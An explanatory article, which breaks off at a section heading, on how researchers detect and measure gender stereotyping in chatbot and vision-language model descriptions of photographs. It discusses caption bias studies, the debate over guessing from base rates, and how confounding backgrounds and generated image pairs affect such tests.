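# Gender stereotypes in chatbot descriptions of photographs

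## What happens when a chatbot describes a person in a photograph

Most widely used chatbots accept photographs as well as text. A user uploads a picture, asks what is in it, and gets back anything from a sentence to several paragraphs about the people, their clothes, what they are doing and where. The answer comes from a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and produces text. When the picture shows a person, the answer usually mentions things people associate with gender, especially hair and clothing, and often states a gender.

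An observer can judge only perceived gender from a photograph, which is the gender they assign to a person from appearance and may differ from the person's own. Nearly all the research uses only the categories "man" and "woman". A gender stereotype is a fixed belief about what men or women are like, and a description is stereotyped if its wording depends on perceived gender beyond what the photograph shows. For example, a model might write "nurse" for a woman in blue scrubs and "doctor" for a man in the same scrubs, though nothing in the photographs justifies the difference. An invented detail, which research papers call a hallucination, is something in the description that isn't in the photograph, such as a necklace on a bare neck. A model can stereotype without inventing details, for instance by mentioning smiles only when women smile, and it can also invent details without stereotyping,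 such as an imaginary wristwatch on everyone.

The wording matters most to blind people, who often cannot check it. Be My Eyes (2026), whose app offers both sighted volunteers and an AI describer, reported more than 1 million blind or low-vision users in March 2026, though not all of them use the AI. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Of the app's initial descriptions, 91.8% contained no invented detail, but about 22% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. The first figure accounts only for false statements, so the app could still have chosen which true details to include based on a person's gender. In earlier interviews that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues review, people described using such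 a tool to coordinate outfits and post on social media, where the words for clothes and looks matter a good deal. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reviews research in which blind users were more likely than sighted evaluators to find a fluent wrong answer plausible.

The other large use is alt text, the written description of a web page image that screen-reading software reads aloud. Norway's National Museum has a pilot in which AI drafts descriptions of its collection. The museum's *Responsible use of AI in the collection* limits them to "observable elements" and lets staff edit them. The Coalition for Networked Information reports that Stanford University has run similar experiments on library images, with human reviewers. The American Foundation for the Blind warns that AI-written alt text can include fictional people.

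### From pixels to words

Companies mostly keep the designs of their commercial chatbots private, but several open models have published designs. Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, first cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A picture of 896 by 896 pixels makes 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. A smaller network then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, leaving 1,024 vectors for the whole picture (*VTCBench*, 2025).

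The last component is a language model, the same kind of program that runs a text-only chatbot. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector too. The merged image vectors have the same format, so they can go into the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 instead keeps the image vectors separate from the text and uses extra layers, one after every fourth layer of the language model, to draw information from them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls these cross-attention layers.

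Either way, the model writes the description one token at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | image, prompt, tokens written so far)

*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sets out the simplest method of generating text, in which the model adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the whole computation until it produces an end marker. Many chatbots instead draw at random among the likely tokens, so the same photograph can yield two different descriptions.

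Now suppose the model has written "a woman in a" and the next word is open. The image may supply it, because the patches below the woman's face contain a red dress. The text may supply it as well, since in the writing the model learned from, "dress" often follows "a woman in a". *Residual Decoding* (2026) gives this second influence a definition. The language prior is the probability the model would assign from the text alone, with no image, and the contribution of the image is the difference

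log p(word | image, text) − log p(word | text)

In a hypothetical example, the word "dress" has a probability of 0.3 without the photograph. If the photograph plainly shows a dress, the probability might rise to 0.9. If it shows a trouser suit, the probability might fall to 0.02 because the image outweighs the text. If it shows a woman behind a desk, visible only from the shoulders up, the probability may stay at 0.3. The difference is then zero, so if the model writes "dress" anyway, the word came from the text.

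A reader who sees only the finished sentence can't tell these cases apart. In the first case, the image and the text both favoured "dress", and the description was correct. The word "woman" presumably came from the image, but once written, it is part of the text and can influence every word after it. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) separates the influence of the image from that of the text by having the model fill in a blank with and without the image, then comparing the two words.

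Image content affects the wording, at least in the models researchers have examined internally. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads, small units that pass information from one part of the input to another. They found 100 heads that attend to whichever region the model is describing. When they forced those heads to attend to one panel of a six-panel comic strip, the answer matched that panel 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. The text already written also affects what the model describes next. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) had the model list letters from a strip of panels. At every token, it recomputed which part of the image to use next by matching the answers already written to their places in the image. Neither experiment dealt with gender, and comic panels are very different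 from portraits.

Training gives text some advantage over images. The language model has usually learned from a huge amount of writing before it receives its first image. The usual objective then trains it to predict the next token, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that this objective does not separately reward preserving the information in the image vectors.

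### Where the associations come from

Chatbots learn some of these associations from plain text, before they train on any images. The rest come from text paired with images, some of which people wrote for that purpose. MS-COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, has five human captions per picture. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted more than 200,000 words for people in its training captions, and over half of them were gendered. Caption writers sometimes chose a gendered word without grounds, such as "man" for a snowboarder whose gender the photograph did not show. People also tend to mention what is unusual, so they write "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse". They also assume that a woman with a child is its mother.

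Web text is much more plentiful. Meta trained the image encoder of Llama 3 on 2.5 billion image–text pairs. Nobody reads through a collection that large, but researchers can label one automatically. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* for a public set of 400 million images with their alt text. Of the nearly 200 million people their software found, about 42% looked like men and 35% like women; most of the rest were unclear. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the images would predict. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

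Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such pairings reappear in CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. For about 2,000 social-role words, such as "sailor", they compared how often the accompanying picture showed a woman with how strongly a trained model linked the word to women. The two measures were correlated, with the web pairings accounting for 60 to 70% of the variation between words. Neither model writes descriptions, so the percentage does not carry over to chatbots. The models are still fairly closely connected to chatbots, because some vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a CLIP network as their vision encoder.

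Other models write a growing share of the captions used to train chatbots. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used a version of the older Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite captions from the web for training Qwen3-VL. This can pass the older model's associations on to the newer one.

### Captioning research before chatbots

The first systems that researchers tested for this did not write sentences at all. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that labelled a photograph with an activity and with whoever was performing it. In the training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. In the program's labels for new photographs, 16% were. Zhao and colleagues called this bias amplification. Their measure starts from a share,

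b(activity, man) = c(activity, man) / [c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman)]

where c counts how often the two occur together. They computed it once for the training data and once for the output, and did the same for women. Where a gender was already in the majority, its share grew by 0.05 on average, and by 0.07 for activities in which that majority exceeded 70%.

Part of the explanation is that a program rewarded only for accuracy does best, when a picture is unclear, by always choosing the more common answer. A two-to-one majority in the data can therefore become nearly unanimous in the unclear cases. The measure also depends on the new photographs containing the same mix of men and women as the old ones. If they don't, part of a change in the share may accurately reflect the new mix.

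Burns and colleagues studied captions themselves. Their starting system joined an image-recognition network to an older type of language network that also wrote word by word. It used the wrong gender for 34% of photographs of women and 4% of photographs of men. Men outnumbered women about three to one in the data, but balancing the numbers in training barely helped, possibly because particular objects still appeared mostly with one gender. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, the person was a man in 40% of those written by humans and 81% of those written by the system.

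The researchers also tested which part of the photograph led the system to write "man" or "woman" by blanking out one small region at a time and measuring how far the word's probability dropped. The region that mattered most was on the person in only 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a random point. So the system could get the gender right based on other parts of the photograph. Their remedy, Equalizer, trained the system on extra copies of the photographs with the person masked, and penalised it for favouring either gender in those copies. The error rate for women fell to 13%, partly because the system used neutral words like "person" more often.

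Chatbots have since replaced both kinds of system, and the most obvious failure of 2018 has largely disappeared. Girrbach and colleagues report that current vision-language models agree almost perfectly with human judgements of perceived gender. Attention therefore shifts from the gender word to the rest of the description.

### What descriptions of people contain

Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026), at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, studied that surrounding text in *How LLMs See People*. They collected 300 descriptions from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 1,000 from the much smaller Llama 3.2-Vision. The photographs came from CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity portraits. The researchers counted the words, took the 100 most frequent for each model, and used an algorithm to group the words that tended to occur together.

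Qwen's words fell into seven topics: hair, posture, body build, accessories, clothing, surroundings and facial features. Llama's fell into six less distinct groups: hair, overall presentation, framing of the picture, clothing, facial features and a leftover group of three words. Few of Llama's words concerned accessories. The models differed more in their use of gendered words. "Woman" and "man" were among Llama's three most frequent words, along with "hair". Among Qwen's hundred words, the only one that names a gender is "male", which the algorithm put in the hair group with "short", "parted" and "neatly".

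In the topics from Llama's descriptions, "woman" was grouped with "attire", "appearance" and "elegance", but also with "professional", and "man" with "face", "head", "shoulders" and "background". Roxo and colleagues are cautious about reading stereotypes into these groupings, saying that the two words add little to their topics, but they think Llama's emphasis on gender could reinforce stereotypes. Naming a person's gender is not in itself a stereotype, and whether a description should name it is a separate question.

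The design limits what anyone can conclude from the topics. The prompt asked for facial features, body type, posture, clothing and accessories by name, so it is no surprise that the models wrote about them. Both models added hair and background, which the prompt did not name, though it did invite "any other observable details". It also told them to be objective and to avoid assumptions, which an ordinary user rarely does. The grouping methods differed as well. For Qwen the researchers counted words that shared a sentence, and for Llama, whose output read more like bullet points, words within five of each other, so the contrast in sharpness may owe something to the method. (The paper's results section, confusingly, names the sentence method for Llama too.)

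Celebrity portraits are also a narrow sample. They show groomed people, often dressed for an event and cropped close to the face, with little sign of work or home life. The researchers never sorted the descriptions by the perceived gender of the person in the photograph. The published counts would look the same whether Llama used "elegance" for women in evening gowns, or used it for women in plain shirts but not for men in plain shirts.

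## Telling a stereotype from an accurate description

To find out whether descriptions are stereotyped, a tester has to compare each one with a record of what its photograph shows. Before choosing any photographs, the tester has to decide which ways descriptions might depend on gender to look for, and who will judge what is in each picture. The tester also needs a rule for unclear pictures, since people disagree about whether a model should guess from what is common among women or men.

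### Four ways a description can depend on gender

The clearest case of a stereotype is an invented detail that appears more often in descriptions of one gender. For example, a model might write that a woman in trousers is wearing a dress, but never make that mistake about a man.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, looked for errors like this in captions from VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time. They compared 17,360 captions with human labels for the same photographs, and 65% of the captions contained at least one word that the labels did not support. In about two thirds of these cases, the word named something missing from the picture. Most of the others involved ideas that no picture can show directly, such as an opinion of someone's character. Wang and colleagues treat the 65% as an upper bound because the labels were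 incomplete. The figure also covers all the photographs together, so it does not show whether captions had more errors for women or for men.

A model can also infer gender from a garment or job. It might write "woman" for someone in an apron with their back to the camera, or "man" for a masked surgeon in an operating theatre. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (2023) calls this context-to-gender bias and creates examples of it for training. Its method removes the gender words from human captions and trains a program to guess the gender from the remaining text. When the program guesses wrong, the method swaps the caption's gender words to match the guess, so a caption about a man in a kitchen might become one about a woman.

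This kind of inference is hard to notice when it gives the correct answer, which Burns and colleagues call being "right for the wrong reasons". To expose it, a tester needs photographs that go against the usual pattern, such as men in aprons. Even then, the tester may not be able to tell from the wording what caused an error. If a model describes a man in a long robe as "a woman in a dress", it may have mistaken the robe for a dress and inferred that the wearer was a woman, or taken him for a woman and then misread the robe.

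In selective mention, every statement is true, but the model mentions an object for one gender and omits it for the other. For example, a man and a woman both wear ties, and the model mentions only his. Wang and colleagues checked whether captions mentioned objects that were in the photographs, controlling statistically for the objects' size and position. Captions mentioned ties less often when the largest person in the picture was a woman, and dresses less often when it was a man. Some of the dresses were worn by people in the background, so it was reasonable to leave them out. The researchers found a gender difference for 23 types of object, but this total is weak evidence because they started from 500 types, and about 25 of those would pass a 95% threshold by chance.

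People do the same when they write captions. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined a collection of over 30,000 photographs with five human descriptions each. Describers mentioned a baby's ethnicity in 5 of 504 pictures of white babies, 3 of 66 of Asian babies and 4 of 36 of Black babies. The counts are small, but they show why it was worth sorting all the baby pictures by hand. In the few pictures where anyone mentioned a white baby's ethnicity, one description in five did so, but fewer than 1% of all pictures of white babies had any such description.

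Finally, a model may use different words for the same thing, such as "blouse" on a woman and "shirt" on a man when the garments are alike. Both words may be acceptable, so a check for false statements would miss the difference. But if a model calls a woman a "nurse" and a man a "doctor" when both wear identical scrubs, at most one of the words is true of each person, and the photograph may support neither. One photograph in van Miltenburg's collection shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, and two of its five descriptions refer to him as her boss.

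If a chatbot calls a woman in plain scrubs a "nurse," a tester could count the error as a different word or as an invented detail. The tester should decide which in advance, or the same error may count twice.

### Comparing errors instead of totals

Suppose a tester has photographs of 100 women and 100 men and records whether a model mentions a dress. These numbers are invented:

| | Women | Men |
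|---|---|---|
| Wearing a dress | 40 | 2 |
| Wearing a dress, and the model mentions one | 38 | 1 |
| Not wearing a dress | 60 | 98 |
| Not wearing a dress, but the model mentions one | 6 | 0 |
| All mentions of a dress | 44 | 1 |

In the chatbot descriptions, 44% of the women and 1% of the men are described as wearing dresses, a raw gap of 43 percentage points. Most of that gap is accurate, since 40% of the women and 2% of the men are actually wearing dresses, a true gap of 38 points.

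The remaining 5 points don't measure the amount of stereotyping, because they combine different errors. The model invented 6 dresses on women, missed 2 real ones on women and missed 1 on a man, and 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. If it had missed 6 of the women's dresses and neither of the men's, the raw gap would have been 38 points, the same as the true gap, even though the model would still have invented 6 dresses.

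A better measure looks only at people who are not wearing dresses. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(mentioned | absent, woman) = 6/60 = 10%

P(mentioned | absent, man) = 0/98 = 0%

If the six errors had been distributed at random among these 158 people, all six would have involved women about once in 400 tries. So the difference is probably real, although the sample is small.

This comparison separates invention from accurate reporting because it doesn't count dresses that people are wearing. If another model mentioned 95% of real dresses and invented one for 3% of people without them, regardless of gender, it would mention dresses for about 40% of women and 5% of men in the same photographs. Its raw gap would be 35 points even though it treated women and men identically.

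A tester has to compare misses separately, among people who are wearing dresses. The model missed 2 of 40 women's dresses, or 5%, and 1 of 2 men's, or 50%, but that difference depends on a single photograph. A model that missed 5% of dresses regardless of who wore them would still miss at least one of the two men's about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the men's miss rate runs from about 1% to 99%. To find out whether the model overlooks dresses on men, a tester needs far more photographs of men in dresses than an ordinary collection contains.

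Even the difference between 10% and 0% could arise without a stereotype. Some people without dresses wear jeans, but others wear clothes that are easier to mistake for a dress, such as a long tunic or a skirt with a matching top. Suppose 12 of the 60 women wear such clothes and none of the 98 men do. A model that calls half of these outfits dresses, whoever is wearing them, would make the same six errors. To rule this out, the tester has to compare women and men in similar clothes, or use matched photographs, which differ in the person's perceived gender and as little else as possible.

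### Who decides what the photograph shows

The measure also depends on someone deciding that no dress is there. Wang and colleagues warn that human labels and captions are unreliable for this, and research on how people describe pictures supports them. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) notes that paid describers often speculate about a picture even when their instructions forbid it. Dutch and German speakers do this as well as English speakers. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), they also tended to call a woman with an infant the mother, and describers in all three languages took one woman for a grandmother.

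Labellers who share the model's stereotypes can hide its errors. If a labeller calls a tunic a dress because a woman is wearing it, and the model does the same, the tester will mark the model's description as correct. Covering the person's face and hair before labellers see the photograph should reduce the problem, though the cut of the clothes may still suggest a gender.

Cropped photographs also make it harder to decide whether a dress is "absent". A woman shown only from the shoulders up may well be wearing one. Since the test concerns descriptions of photographs, "absent" has to mean that the picture does not show a dress, even if she was wearing one. But this definition assumes that a model should not add details the picture does not show, and some people would dispute that.

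### The dispute over base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a population. In the invented sample, the base rate of dresses is 40% for women and 2% for men. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence from a particular picture:

P(dress | view) / P(no dress | view) = [P(dress) / P(no dress)] × [P(view | dress) / P(view | no dress)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often this view would occur with a dress than without one. For a woman, the odds before looking are 40 to 60, and for a man 2 to 98. If the likelihood ratio is the same for both, the results are:

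| What the photograph shows | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a dress, woman | Chance of a dress, man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that helps | 1 | 40% | 2% |
| A neckline more common on dresses | 3 | 67% | 6% |
| The whole garment, in good light | 1,000 | over 99% | 95% |

When a dress is clearly visible, the base rate makes little difference, and a model should write "dress" for either person. If the picture gives no evidence about the clothing, the base rate alone doesn't justify "dress" even for the woman, who is more likely to be wearing something else. The dispute is mostly about pictures like the one with the neckline, where the same visual evidence makes a dress likely on a woman and unlikely on a man.

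Defenders of using base rates point out that ignoring them produces more errors. In a hypothetical hospital, 80 of 100 women in scrubs are nurses and 20 are doctors, while 40 of 100 men in scrubs are nurses and 60 are doctors. If nothing else in the photographs indicates a person's job, a model that writes "nurse" for every woman and "doctor" for every man is right 140 times out of 200. A model that ignores gender does best by writing "nurse" for everyone, which is right 120 times.

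Some psychologists think people already reason in roughly this way. According to *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, stereotypes often influence judgements of a person when other information is missing or ambiguous, and have little or no effect when that information is clear and relevant. The article adds that only a handful of studies have tested whether relying on a stereotype makes such judgements more accurate, though they usually found that it did.

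People object when others use group statistics to judge an individual, but they make the same kind of judgment themselves. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Nurses perform some minor surgery and most doctors in the United States were men, so by Bayes' rule the man was more likely to be a doctor. But 93% of participants said the two were equally likely, and they rated someone who chose the man as unfair and unintelligent. In a later study, other participants imagined a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and learned that one of them had performed surgery. On average, they gave the man an 86% chance of being the doctor if he had performed it, and the woman a 78% chance if she had, close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own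 assumptions.

Participants objected much less when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, although the reasoning was the same. So when a tester asks people whether descriptions seem stereotyped, the answers may depend on the prestige of the job as well as on what the model did.

The case against guessing is based on the people it misdescribes. At the invented hospital, the more accurate model is right about 70% of people, but it gets everyone who departs from the pattern wrong, calling all 20 female doctors nurses and all 40 male nurses doctors. Writing "a person in blue scrubs" would give less information but would be accurate for everyone.

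Another objection is practical, since people who rely on a base rate may stop looking for other evidence. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner recounts how a white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin while he was hosting a party at his Washington club. Nearly all the attendants were Black and few members were, so the base rate seemed to favour her assumption that he was an attendant. But the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, and he was 80 years old. Gardiner argues that she made an ordinary mistake about evidence by concentrating on his race and overlooking his clothes. A model that writes "nurse" for a woman whose badge reads "surgeon" makes the same mistake, which can be faulted on the evidence alone, without a theory of fairness.

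The base rate may also be wrong. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men across occupations, though US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. In one set of celebrity photographs with verified ages, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. A caption calling one of those women young could be accurate. But a model would be stereotyping if it learned from such pictures that women at work are young and applied this to an unclear photograph of an office. Some chatbots' guesses about jobs contradict the real proportions, so those guesses cannot be defended on grounds of accuracy.

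In a book that Trakas (2025) summarises in *Introduction to the book symposium*, the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot argues that several factors affect whether a stereotype leads to an accurate judgement, besides whether it reflects some aspect of reality. In her view, it is not enough to apply such a stereotype only when the evidence about a case is ambiguous, because the other factors still matter.

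Part of the disagreement is about the word "stereotype". According to Puddifoot's (2026) review in *Book Review*, Erin Beeghly's *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* says that to stereotype an individual is to "judge that person by group membership". By that definition, a correct guess from an accurate base rate is still stereotyping, and whether it is wrong to make the guess is a separate question. Beeghly argues that stereotyping can be wrong in many ways, including disrespect and harm, and that none of these applies to every case.

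### How sure a model should be before it states something

Asking how much evidence a statement needs can help resolve the dispute. Basu, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, argues that a belief about someone can need more evidence to be justified when being wrong would be morally worse. Gardiner replies that this makes justification depend on factors unrelated to whether the belief is true. A person could then learn something that supports a belief and become less justified in holding it, because the new information also made being wrong morally worse.

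Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, try to avoid the conflict by working within Bayes' rule. In their example, a reliable study of universities finds that 70% of the women employed there are administrative assistants and 30% are faculty. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at one. They argue that you need not put the chance that she is an assistant at 70%, because rationality leaves some freedom in your starting belief before you see the study, and the consequences of error can guide that choice. But the freedom is rather limited here because the study covered 500 women. Someone who began with no view would end up at almost exactly 70%. To end up at 50%, a person would need a starting belief as strong as if they had already observed at least 200 female faculty members.

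For a description, it is simpler to account for the harm of errors when deciding whether to write a word than to adjust the probability. Suppose a false statement does nine times as much harm as a true one does good. The model should then write "dress" only when the chance of a dress is above 90%. In the invented sample, this requires a likelihood ratio above 13.5 for a woman and above 441 for a man. Raising the standard prevents careless guesses, but the wording still depends on gender, since the model would call a garment with a likelihood ratio of 100 a "dress" on a woman but not on a man.

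A model could therefore use accurate base rates perfectly and still have a higher P(mentioned | absent, woman) than P(mentioned | absent, man). The difference shows that the model's wording depends on the person's gender as well as on what is in the photograph. Someone who accepts guessing from base rates could agree with that result and still deny that the model is at fault. A tester who counts the difference as a fault is assuming that such guessing is wrong, and should say so when reporting the result.

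There is good reason to take that side for descriptions in particular, because readers usually treat a description as a report of what is in the picture. Philosophie.ch (2022), a philosophy website, sets out several positions on cases like Franklin's. On one, statistics never justify an outright belief about an individual. On another, the woman at the club may hold her belief and is wrong only to act on it. On either view, a model does nothing wrong by privately assigning "nurse" a probability of 80%, but it does go wrong if it writes "a nurse" without indicating that this is a guess.

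In the invented hospital, this can make a blind listener overconfident. If the model writes "nurse" for every woman in scrubs, the word gives no information about her job, because the model would have used it for a female doctor too. A listener who knows that 80% of the women there are nurses should stay 80% sure that she is a nurse. But if they take the word for an observation, and assume that the model is 20 times as likely to write it for a nurse as for a doctor, they will in effect count the base rate twice and become almost 99% sure.

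Banning all inference would go too far. As *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* observes, it is hard to describe an image without interpreting it, and even "kitchen" is inferred from a sink and some cupboards. A model can still separate what is visible from what it infers by writing "a woman in blue scrubs, possibly a nurse", so that the listener can decide how much to trust the guess.

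Hedging can depend on gender. A model might write "a doctor" for a man in scrubs and "possibly a doctor" for a woman in the same scrubs, and a tester who counted only the word "doctor" would find no difference. It is safer to record flat statements, hedged guesses and omissions separately, and to compare each between women and men in otherwise similar photographs.

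## Choosing photographs in which only gender differs

Ordinary collections of photographs contain few good matches for a tester who wants to compare women and men in similar clothes. Women and men also tend to appear in different places and next to different things. A confounding feature is an object, colour or background that correlates with gender in a set of photographs and may itself cause a difference in the descriptions. If a collection shows most of its women in kitchens and most of its men in workshops, a model that responds only to the room will still describe the two groups differently.

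Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, credit Nicole Meister and colleagues with discovering such features earlier in two large collections, COCO and OpenImages. In 2023 Meister's team reported that pictures of women often had warmer colours than pictures of men. Objects and backgrounds also predicted gender, even with the person masked.

### How the surroundings affect a gender test

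Hirota and colleagues looked for the same features in four benchmarks, which are standard sets of labelled test photographs. They trained separate programs to predict gender, each from only one kind of information. For objects, it was a list of the things detection software had found in the picture. For background, it was the photograph with the person blacked out. For colour, it was the picture shrunk to a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, and for lighting, a similar grid meant to keep only the brightness. Each program saw equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

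| Benchmark | Photographs | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 4,724 | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 28,785 | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 5,960 | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 10,862 | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

The list of objects revealed the most about a person's gender. The detection software can recognize thousands of kinds of object, so the list may include things people wear or carry, such as ties and handbags, as well as furniture.

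Gender can affect a model's output by two routes. On the direct route, the wording depends on how the person looks (gender → output). On the indirect route, gender goes along with a background, and the background affects the wording (gender → background → output). The link between gender and background comes from how people took and collected the photographs, and the model has no part in it. A plain comparison of women and men adds the two routes together:

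P(word | women) = sum over all backgrounds of P(word | woman, background) × P

Suppose a model writes "cheerful" in 30% of its descriptions of people in kitchens and 10% of its descriptions of people elsewhere, whatever their gender. If half of the women and a fifth of the men in a collection are in kitchens, the model will describe 20% of the women and 14% of the men as cheerful. This 6-point gap would disappear if everyone were photographed in the same kitchen. Backgrounds can also hide a gap. If the model were 6 points more likely to call a man cheerful than a woman in the same setting, it would use the word for 20% of both groups in this collection.

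To measure the indirect route, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs but left the people alone. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, blurred the background, shifted the hues or changed the brightness. People who looked at a sample of the altered pictures still agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers then put 81 questions to six vision-language models, such as whether the person was friendly, could work independently or would be better suited to be a teacher. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The measure, which comes from an earlier study of 22 models, is the yes-gap:

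YGap = share of "Yes" answers for men − share of "Yes" answers for women

They computed it for the original and the altered photographs, and expressed the difference as a relative change:

Δ = 100 × |(YGap before − YGap after) / YGap before|

Even the weakest blur changed the gap of one model, mPLUG-Owl3, by 175% on COCO-gender. The strongest blur changed another model's gap by 203% on MIAP. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed gaps by up to 49%, and shifting the hues changed them by up to 26%. Changing the brightness changed gaps by less than 10%, which fits the finding that lighting is a weak predictor of gender. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure how models respond to the surroundings "rather than actual gender bias".

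That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. In the 175% change, the gap grew from 0.92 to 2.53 percentage points, in favour of women both times. None of the gaps on the original photographs exceeded 3.82 points, so small changes can look large as percentages. On MIAP, for example, weak blurring moved LLaVA-OneVision's gap by 0.57 points, a change of 88%. Blacking out a tenth of the objects moved LLaVA-1.5's gap by 0.45 points, but this was only a 20% change because that model started with a larger gap. The researchers left out gaps below half a point for this reason, but many of those they kept were below one point.

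The same problem affects their warning about rankings. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased after they blacked out objects. That ranking omits InternVL-2.5, whose gap was 0.00. Qwen2-VL's first place meant very little, because its gap before the change was 0.65 points and the next two models had gaps of 0.68 and 0.72.

Blurring the backgrounds almost tripled mPLUG-Owl3's gap, whereas it should have made the gap smaller if the backgrounds had caused it. Perhaps the backgrounds had been hiding a gap, as in the kitchen example, or perhaps the model answers differently when a picture looks odd. The comparison with lighting can't show which explanation is right, because a small change in brightness alters a photograph much less than a heavy blur does. Across all the results, altering features that predicted gender better tended to shift the gap more, but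 the correlation was 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

Altering a photograph can also remove real evidence. A blackboard suggests that someone might be a teacher, so a model that used it properly would change its answer once the blackboard was gone. Hirota and colleagues mention this risk, called over-adjustment, when they discuss removing features that are correlated with gender. The risk is even more serious in a test of descriptions, because a good description should change when part of the scene disappears.

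The models in the study were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones may respond to backgrounds more strongly or less strongly. The study still gives a good reason to distrust a gap of one or two points in ordinary photographs.

The researchers recommend publishing Δ next to every measure of bias. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and an average change of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a change of 50%. This seems wrong, because a gap of 0.03 that grew by half would be 0.045, still below 0.05. Reporting the gap in percentage points before and after each alteration is clearer. For descriptions, a tester could blur the backgrounds, ask for new descriptions and compare only the words about the person. If the new descriptions mention nonexistent dresses on women as often as before, the backgrounds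 probably weren't the cause.

The earlier 22-model study took the simpler precaution of cropping the photographs closely around each person. Cropping removes most of the background but leaves the clothes, and it takes away context that a chatbot would normally have.

### Generated pairs

A tester can produce images with matching surroundings instead of correcting for differences in them. Fraser and Kiritchenko did this in 2023 with the image generator Midjourney for *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They generated a picture of, for example, a person cooking dinner, then asked for variations of it until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man who looked alike in most other ways. Their set, PAIRS, has 50 scenes and 200 images.

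In 20 of the scenes the person could have either of two jobs, one that mostly men do in the United States and one that mostly women do. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked four models which of the two jobs the person had and told them to choose only one. They scored an answer as 1 for the male-dominated job, −1 for the female-dominated job and 0 for a refusal or any other job. They considered a response unbiased if the model declined to choose, or if it relied on a clue such as an expensive suit and gave the same answers for all four people.

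None of the models met this standard. Each had a higher average score for men than for women, and all four differences were statistically significant. All four tended to describe men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses. They also tended to describe a man with a headset as a system administrator and a woman with one as a receptionist, and to describe the man in a restaurant as the manager and the woman as the server.

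Each average covers 120 answers, but the evidence is weaker than that number implies, because the researchers had only 20 scenes and asked every question three times about the same images. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but not whether the result would hold for other people in other scenes.

The pairs also had small, unavoidable differences in the background, which Fraser and Kiritchenko accepted if a person looking at the images would find them irrelevant. They add that if such differences make a model more biased, that is a problem too. They are right, though it may be a different problem. Random differences should mostly cancel out over many scenes, but differences that follow gender will not. If the generator tends to give women tighter scrubs or more make-up, the test will again measure the effects of clothes and make-up along with gender.

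An either-or question also reveals little about what a model would write when asked for a description. Fraser and Kiritchenko did ask for descriptions and stories, but only for ten scenes that might suggest a crime. One model, mPLUG-Owl, mentioned a nonexistent gun in the matched images showing Black people, both in the scene with a baseball bat and in the one with a ski mask. Newer models have replaced all four that they tested, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept the design.

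### Generated sets at a larger scale

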